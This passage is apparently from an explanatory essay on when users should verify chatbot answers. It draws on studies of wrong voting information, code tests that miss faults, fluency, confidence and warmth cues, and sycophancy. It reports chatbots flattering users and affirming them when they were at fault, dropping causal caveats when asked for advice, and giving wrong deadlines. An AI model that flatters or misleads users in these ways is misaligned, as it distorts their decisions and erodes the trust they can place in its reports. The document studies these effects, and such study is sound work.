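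The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In the last row, a long answer with one wrong date counts as an error even if the date doesn't affect what the user does. In the rule, *p* is the share of answers that would lead to a loss, so 5.9% is a better figure for it than 13.9%. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the answers in their test could meaningfully mislead a voter, but they also marked an answer as incomplete if someone who followed it could still have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. The harmful share in their test could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 29%.

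The choice of chatbot made a large difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Language also mattered, as the figure across all six chatbots was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

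These error rates are probably not typical of lookups. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they put each question to each chatbot only once. They tested the models that were the free defaults in June, and developers have released stronger ones since. But anyone looking up a rule that changed recently is in much the same position as those voters.

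Suppose checking her state's election website would take a voter $1 worth of time and catch 95% of errors. With *p* at 5.9%, she should check if losing her vote would cost her more than about $18. The official page also contains the answer, so checking takes no longer than looking up the deadline there without the chatbot. The chatbot saves her effort mainly if it takes her to the right page. The States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to the official state site less than half the time.

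Following a link the chatbot gives is a weaker check. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Many of the errors came from cited websites that were wrong and appeared to be partly the work of AI. A voter who opened one of those links would find that the page supported the claim and become more confident in a mistake. She also cannot estimate *p* from the citations alone. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between chatbots' citation habits and their accuracy, and the two most accurate models differed drastically in how many sources they cited.

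### Code that passes its tests

For code, the weak point is often *d*. When a program stops with an error, the user at least knows that something is wrong. But De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* that code from language models can be syntactically correct, run, and still do the wrong thing.

A test catches only faults that affect the cases it covers. If the woman totals a month with no refunds, a program that adds refunds instead of subtracting them will pass. Suppose four in ten possible faults would show up only on unusual invoices, such as those with refunds. Then her test catches at most 60% of errors. At that rate, it saves her £30 and leaves an expected loss of £20. The test is still well worth £5, but a clean result would make the program seem safer than it is.

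She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop testing. If the first test catches 90% of errors, the remaining expected loss is £5, so a second £5 test cannot save more than it costs. If the first test catches 60%, the remaining expected loss is £20, and a second test that catches half of the remaining errors would reduce it by £10. She should run the second test on a month with refunds and part-payments, since another ordinary month would mostly repeat the first test.

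She could ask the chatbot to write the tests, which makes *c* very small. But if it wrote the program with a wrong assumption about how she handles refunds, it may write the tests with the same assumption, and the program will pass them all. She can avoid this by working out the expected totals herself.

METR found that maintainers would reject some code that passes a benchmark's tests, which hints at the same problem in professional software. But maintainers also reject code for being hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of a project, so the finding doesn't measure how many programs are faulty.

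### How people say they check

Surveys give very different impressions of how often people check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. But 67% of the 153 frequent chatbot users surveyed for *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. About 70% of Pyae's respondents were students, most of them in technical subjects. Both results could also be true of the same people, since someone who usually double-checks may still use some answers without checking them.

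In Pyae's survey, 68% of respondents said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. This order roughly fits the rule, because facts and numbers take little effort to check. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported a moderate amount of double-checking, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. Their most common methods were searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and looking at what other internet users had said.

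Some people adjust to the stakes, though not always as the rule recommends. About one in nine respondents in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described adapting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the answer has to be correct. Higher stakes make a check more valuable, but they don't make the answer less likely to be right. Someone can therefore think an answer is probably right and still have good reason to check it.

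In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they spot invented facts mentioned some kind of verification. Of these, 70% referred to other sources, such as lecture slides and textbooks, and 30% to going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. This second method is a weaker check than it looks because it isn't independent. But it takes almost no effort, so it can be worth doing even if it catches only one error in five and leaves four-fifths of the expected loss.

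Even a good source may not help a student who can't judge what it says. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes interviews in which one student ran code and compared the results with the source material, while another treated agreement between AI tools as a check. A third had accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar point of tax law, and concluded that judging such answers depends on understanding the field. For that student, *d* was low on tax law, though it might have been higher for an accountant reading the same page.

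De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, a group probably well placed to check a model's answers because they have the tools and reviewing code is part of the job. Most said they would not be comfortable putting a model's code into live use without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turn to a model before documentation or colleagues. Some would consult those only if the model were unavailable, and one would wait for it to come back.

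Asking a model instead of a colleague can weaken the code review that most of the engineers insist on. A colleague who explains how the billing system treats refunds may prevent an error before anyone writes the code. If the engineer asks the model instead, and it answers wrongly and then writes code based on that answer, only the reviewer is left to notice the mistake. This is an inference, because de Souza Santos and colleagues asked about habits and did not count errors. They also chose participants for their range of experience, so the proportions they report may not hold for engineers in general.

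### An experiment with a search button

Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they do. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer with links and a button that opened a Google search. For each person, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

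Participants kept relying on the chatbot even though the means of checking its answers was one click away. If everyone had checked perfectly, the chatbot's accuracy would not have affected whether they chose correctly. In the study's statistical model, however, a participant's odds of choosing correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right.

Most participants either looked things up for every question or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some, although 115 afterwards described themselves as checking only under certain conditions. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people looked it up. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

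Yazan and colleagues conclude that prior trust drives the decision to verify. This seems plausible, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had checked six answers and found three wrong might well report less trust, so checking could also have affected trust. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking (a correlation of 0.01), but he measured each with only one survey question. When he excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still too weak to distinguish from zero.

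The people who never checked were not necessarily careless. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each correct answer. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a perfect check would have earned an average of 5p, or about 14 seconds' pay. By the rule, few searches were worth making for the money. The rule explains less well why so many people did the same thing on every question, as though from habit.

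Web searches did not help much either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, whereas those who tended to consult other AI tools were. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI tool instead. There are two reasons for caution. They had picked questions on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a search was quite likely to confirm the error. Participants also did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so the advantage may have come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from the extra tool.

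Participants also had trouble estimating *p*. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong, and scored slightly worse overall. Those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer. A user usually has a better idea of how much harm a mistake would do her and how long a check would take. She could therefore decide in advance which kinds of answers she will always check, such as anything with a filing deadline, rather than relying on how each answer strikes her.

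## Discounting fluency, length, confidence and warmth

Chatbots produce clear, orderly prose on almost any subject, usually in an assured tone and often in a friendly one, and people tend to take these qualities as signs that the answer is right. Experience soon corrects this impression for some kinds of question, but it can't when the user never finds out which of the well-written answers were wrong.

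### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on a white background and others in yellow, which is harder to read. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, but judged the black ones true more often, whether or not the statements were actually true.

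Ease of reading can be a reasonable guide to truth in ordinary life, because familiar statements are easier to take in and many are familiar because they are true. But a clear font or a good writer can also make a statement easy to read, whether or not it is true.

Repeating a statement can make it seem truer. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, this effect is very robust, while changes in visual contrast, which make text easier or harder to read, have given mixed results. Researchers commonly assume that the effect of repetition depends on what a person already knows, so they often use difficult statements. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so she is probably among the people most open to the effect. The chatbot may also repeat a claim from its opening line in a closing summary, and again when she asks a follow-up question.

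This is an inference from experiments on single sentences, and people don't always go by fluency. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants learned whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, and in the first experiment they relied only on the source. Pictures that should have made the statements easier to take in had no effect. Knowing the source is a weaker safeguard with a chatbot, because all of its answers come from the same source and this doesn't help a user decide which of them to doubt.

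### Polish in people and in chatbots

Suppose the woman with the invoices takes her lease to a solicitor. If he explains it clearly and answers her questions without hesitating, he has probably dealt with many leases, because few people can do that without practice. When he reaches an unusual clause, he may slow down or tell her he needs to look it up. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, note that people show their confidence in how quickly they respond and in their tone of voice, as well as in words, and that they are typically more confident when they are more likely to be right. A solicitor could fake these signs, but one who often bluffs risks complaints and damage to his reputation.

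A chatbot learned to write from a great deal of good prose, so it can write as smoothly about a clause it has misread as about one it has understood. Training may also make it sound more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to be too convincing, because people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations. They also conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever text best supports that answer. They did not test either hypothesis.

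A missing caveat is also only a weak sign that a claim is sound, particularly in advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six descriptions of business data in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, each model kept the appropriate caution in 92% to 100% of its answers. When asked for practical advice on the same data, each did so in only 7% to 18%. A one-sentence follow-up asking the model to reconsider with causal relationships in mind raised the rate to between 71% and 100%.

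So the models could produce the caveats, but mostly left them out when someone wanted advice. If a chatbot recommends a career change because people who change careers are happier, the user can ask whether happier people might simply be more willing to change. The reply also calls for caution, because the question practically states the objection and a model might agree with it even when the evidence is good. Okumura's scenarios could not test for that, because the evidence was weak in all six.

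### What readers learn from an explanation

As a model generates an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. These probabilities contain some information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and researchers can use them to measure the model's confidence, but ordinary users don't see them. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information people could pick up from the model's explanation alone.

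Researchers recruited 301 people in the United States to judge chatbot answers. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions, and the others judged answers from a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Each person read 40 questions with the model's responses and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In one experiment, 122 of these people saw the explanations that the models gave by default.

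The table compares people with models. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Model confidence | People's confidence after reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
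| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers chose questions that spanned a range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, which may have been less than participants had reason to expect. But this doesn't explain why participants rated right answers only slightly above wrong ones.

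In a further experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some responses were bare answers, with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" added. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. An expert might find a mistake in a long explanation that wouldn't be visible in a bare answer, but most of these participants lacked expertise. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on that topic than the rest.

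Participants were less confident in an answer when the chatbot said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used the participants' ratings to simulate a chatbot whose wording matched the model's confidence. In the simulation, people overestimated the models less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own choices on the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to find a better answer. Across these experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is much more useful to people who can look it up or ask someone who knows.

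These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current chatbots from their error rates. A model's confidence is still an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average score of 0.79, on the same measure, across 30 combinations of model and task. In one of its examples, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

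### Confidence that people attribute to machines

People may assume that a machine is sure of itself even when it produces no words. In the largest of seven experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident it had seemed. The researchers told them that the agent was either another person or a robot, but generated the behaviour of both in the same way. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7.

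The difference was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). When the agents named the emotion on a face, there was no significant difference overall. The extra confidence therefore seems to depend partly on whether people expect machines to be good at the task.

The source of advice can also affect what people do. In a version of the image task, 52 participants made their own choice and then saw advice from an algorithm or another person. When the advice contradicted their choice, their odds of changing their minds were about four times as high if it came from the algorithm as when it came from a person.

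To find out where the extra confidence comes from, Colombatto and Fleming had 57 people watch two algorithms and learn after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The same people then watched both algorithms again without being told the results, and now each was right 65% of the time. They still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1 out of 100. That gap is small, and it could be larger or smaller with a chatbot, because none of the agents in these experiments wrote anything.

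### Friendly answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people more likely to believe false health claims. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared selection and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who used a highly conversational version trusted it more than people who used a less conversational one. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style making people less likely to apply the common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

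The researchers also varied how participants could check the answers. Some had no way to check, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while the rest could ignore it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those with a choice clicked the button, and that trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the icon.

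People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, though this would not apply to those who had to click. The larger limitation is that every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment cannot show whether people would have kept trusting a true answer after checking it.

Yazan and colleagues used both true and false answers in their search experiment. They randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one that gave the same information with emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would agree with it were about twice as high for the warm version. Yet warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Each question had four options, so some of the people whom warmth won over may otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers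 was similar in size but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. (Participants also rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, so even that version seemed fairly friendly.)

A polite phrase on its own probably does little to increase people's reliance on a chatbot. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), players of a trivia game saw only the opening words of an AI system's response, such as "I believe it's", and decided whether to rely on an answer they couldn't see. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the system's warmth by an average of 33%, but reliance by less than 2%.

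Some chatbots also display a few lines of "thinking" before they reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a habit and a difficult feeling of their own with a chatbot. One group read that the chatbot aimed to offer expert, evidence-based guidance, another read that it would offer empathy and a safe environment, and a control group saw no display. The instructions for generating the advice were the same for all three. Participants found the chatbot with the expert display trustworthy and competent, the one with the empathetic display warm and caring, and the one with no display unengaging. The displays gave no evidence that the advice was sound, only statements of good intentions, but someone who feels guilty about neglecting her parents may have little else to judge the advice by.

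### Why experience corrects some impressions

A user's sense that an answer is reliable is a kind of intuition, and psychologists have studied when to trust intuitions. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, while Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition if their environment is regular enough to be predictable and they get enough practice and feedback to learn its regularities. They did not accept confidence as evidence that either condition held.

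The woman with the invoices has a fair chance of meeting both conditions. She sees within seconds whether each program runs or fails, and after a few dozen she may notice that the chatbot handles ordinary invoices well and refunds badly. A well-written explanation will then impress her less, because she has seen similar ones attached to programs that failed. But her knowledge can go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

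She gets almost no feedback of this kind on advice about her partner, because she can't check most of it even afterwards. A hundred such conversations could make the chatbot very familiar to her without making her better at judging its advice.

Suppose a user first believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and gives that belief the same weight as ten past answers, nine right and one wrong. She then checks 50 answers and finds 35 right. Adding the two records gives 44 right out of 60, so her estimate falls to about 73%. If she checks nothing, her estimate stays at 90%, however many answers she reads.

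| What she does with the next 50 answers, 35 of them right | What she records | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checks them all accurately | 35 right, 15 wrong | 44/60, or 73% |
| Checks none | Nothing | 9/10, or 90% |
| Notices only 5 of the 15 errors | 45 right, 5 wrong | 54/60, or 90% |
| Counts the 48 that sound sensible as right | 48 right, 2 wrong | 57/60, or 95% |

Poor feedback can do more harm than none. The user who notices only a third of the errors ends with the same 90% estimate of the chatbot's accuracy as the user who checks nothing, but she now has 60 answers' worth of apparent evidence for it instead of ten. If she then starts checking accurately and finds 35 of the next 50 answers right, her estimate falls only to 81%. The user who judges answers by how they sound becomes more confident even though three in ten are wrong, and with personal advice she may have little else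 to judge by.

### Whether trust in code carries over to advice

A user may also use a chatbot's record in one subject to estimate its accuracy in another. Suppose she knows little about how well it handles leases, and starts with an estimate of 50%, weighted as if it came from ten answers. She has also checked 50 of its programs and found 48 right. If she counts each program as a full answer about leases, her estimate for leases rises to 53/60, or 88%. If she gives each program a tenth of that weight, it rises to 9.8/15, or 65%. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a model that is good at one task is often good at others, but giving the programs too much weight could make her trust its answers about leases too much.

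Kahneman and Klein describe a similar difficulty with human professionals, who may be expert at some of their tasks but not others, and may not know where their expertise ends. A solicitor who is excellent on leases may be poor at predicting how a particular judge will rule. But clients at least know he is a solicitor and wouldn't normally ask him for medical advice. A chatbot has no job title from which users could guess the limits of its competence.

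Some indirect evidence suggests that trust spreads. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment with the two algorithms, a reputation earned on choices people could check influenced how they saw later choices they couldn't check, although the task was the same throughout. In their largest experiment, participants also tended to rate an agent as more confident if they had given a high rating on the previous choice.

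Other findings suggest people do distinguish between subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied more on a system for questions involving calculation than for questions about subjects such as law or philosophy, even when the system expressed the same confidence. A direct test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that did well or badly at coding, then count how many of its right and wrong answers about leases they accepted. Neither group of researchers did this, so their results don't show how much success with code makes people rely on advice.

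### When people trust algorithms too little

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less likely to choose an algorithm over a human forecaster after seeing it make forecasts, including mistakes, even when it had performed better. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

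The two results are compatible, because people in the aversion experiments had watched the algorithm fail. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people also trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, which fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that machines had no overall advantage in the emotion task. People are therefore most likely to trust a machine too much when the task seems objective and they haven't seen it make mistakes. They are more likely to trust it too little after a visible mistake, or when the task seems to need a human. Most of this research concerned algorithms that didn't converse, and Liao and Sundar's results suggest that a conversational manner can weaken people's doubts about using a machine for tasks that seem to need a human.

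Stated doubt can also put people off good answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that low or badly calibrated confidence led users to reject even accurate recommendations. A chatbot that hedged every answer might therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

Seeing a chatbot make mistakes can make a user trust it less. She could therefore end up more suspicious of its code, where she sees it fail, than of its advice about her partner, even if the code is more reliable.

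For most purposes, a user can treat good prose, length and friendliness as no evidence either way, and estimate how likely an answer is to be right from the answers of the same kind that she has checked. If she has checked none, she should remain uncertain, however many she has read. Marking down every fluent answer would not solve the problem, because it would lower her trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

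## Allowing for a chatbot's tendency to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case deserves. If a chatbot agrees that Nice is the capital of France, the user can find the mistake in any atlas, but if it agrees that she was right to stop speaking to her sister, she has nothing to look up. For much personal advice, there is no agreed standard for how much agreement a case deserves. Agreement is also harder to ignore than polish or friendliness, because it is part of the advice and is sometimes correct.

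Most early research measured agreement with claims like the one about Nice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) instead examines what it calls social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you".

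The reply doesn't have to contain anything false either. Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her partner mentions a forgotten birthday, a broken promise about money and, in passing, that he has worked nights since the spring. A chatbot could tell her that many people would be hurt by the birthday and the promise, and leave out the night shifts. She could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental results that fit this case. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth when an AI system chose information to suit their hypotheses.

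A chatbot usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, so even a fair reading of that account will tend to favour the user. Training probably adds to this, because developers adjust models towards answers that raters like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that human raters can prefer responses that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

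### Models and a Reddit jury

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of text. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven models that anyone can download. The researchers used another model to judge whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and left out replies that took no clear position.

| Material | Items | People's rate of affirming the action | Models' average rate |
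|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions, some deceptive or illegal | 6,560 | No rate reported | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be a ratio for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

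Those posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted answer explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

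A Reddit consensus reflects the norms of the people who use that forum, and another community might have been more forgiving, so it isn't ground truth. But it is the opinion of many strangers with no stake in the dispute. Like the models, they had only one side of the story, so missing information can't by itself explain why the models' answers were so much kinder.

The comparison also disadvantages the models because the researchers picked posts that the community had condemned, which fixed the human rate at zero. An individual reader who sometimes disagreed with the majority would have scored above zero too. The 51% also doesn't measure how well the models distinguished people the community had condemned from people it had cleared, since that depends on how often they affirmed the people it had cleared.

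In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 comment in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of highly rated online comments as a baseline. Meng argued that these comments may not capture how people respond to each other in real life, where people are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

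Cheng and colleagues conceded in their published response that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". They had chosen strangers because people often see chatbots as neutral outsiders, and they got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether close friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers did. The right comparison for a user depends on what she wants. It matters a good deal that the chatbot is softer than an outsider if she wants an outside opinion, but it may matter very little if she wants comfort after a bad day.

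### What approval did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their plans in advance. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the narrator had done. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or a disapproving chatbot.

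The table gives the difference that approval made, compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

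Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

Neither a warm, informal style nor the supposed source of a reply made a significant difference to how far participants felt in the right or wanted to make amends. Participants rated a reply as lower in quality and less trustworthy when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgments of the dispute no less. So a user who discounts a chatbot's friendly manner, or reminds herself that it is a machine, may still come away more convinced that she was right. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were the most affected.

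Participants also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the imagined dispute where the style of the replies varied, they reported 6% to 9% more trust in the chatbot when it approved and were about 13% more inclined to return to it.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. The results therefore can't show how much approval hardened people and how much disapproval softened them. A later test gives some reason to think that disapproval accounted for part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than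 a conversation with a neutral one. These aren't quite the outcomes that Cheng and colleagues measured, so both results could be true.

Nobody knew who was in the right in the real conflicts, either, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. But the researchers assigned the chatbot's approval or disapproval at random, so its verdict influenced people whether or not they were in the right.

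### Three weeks of conversations

Regularly talking to a chatbot may matter more than a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

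People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The people who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people and were no more certain of their views than the neutral group.

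These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow or fade. But when a user can't check a chatbot's advice, a friend who also knows the other person is one of her few protections. If repeated approval makes her a little less inclined to ask that friend, it weakens that protection as well as her judgment.

### When sycophantic advice still helps

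The most substantial evidence on the other side is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after a few minutes with a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it also became somewhat more accurate. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive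 them further apart than having no chatbot.

This is probably because the chatbot supplied useful information along with the flattery, and people who expected flattery allowed for it. That is encouraging for someone choosing between investments, but it may not apply to a quarrel, where the chatbot knows only what the user has told it and has much less to add. Participants in the experiment could send a ready-made message describing the whole task, but there is no such neutral description of two years of arguments. Also, if a task has no correct answer, people whose decisions end up closer together haven't necessarily made better ones.

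The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether people in a quarrel would have done better alone. The two studies are therefore compatible, because ordinary AI advice can be better than none on many decisions, while approval from a chatbot can still be worse than criticism when the user was at fault in a dispute.

### How often it happens in real conversations

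To study sycophancy in ordinary use, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance, meaning that users wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. (People often follow such guidance, according to a British trial that Anthropic cites.)

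An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but relationships came up more often and so accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains, and Anthropic gives this as part of the reason for the 25% rate of sycophancy on relationships. More frequent pushback can be only a small part of the reason. If the rates of 18% and 9% held for every subject, pushback in 21% of conversations would give an overall rate of about 11%, and pushback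 in 15% would give about 10%. Most of the gap between 9% and 25% must have some other cause. For example, pushback may have a stronger effect when the subject is a partner, or one-sided accounts may be more of a problem there.

The grader was itself a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and staff checked only a small subset of its grades by hand. If its standard for reasonable sympathy was close to that of the model it was grading, it would have missed the least obvious cases. It also had only the user's side of the story. The true rate could therefore be well above 9%, or it could be lower if the grader counted ordinary kindness as sycophancy. The 9% is compatible with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because they had selected people who were probably in the wrong, while Anthropic's sample included everyone who asked for guidance.

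### How much agreement people want

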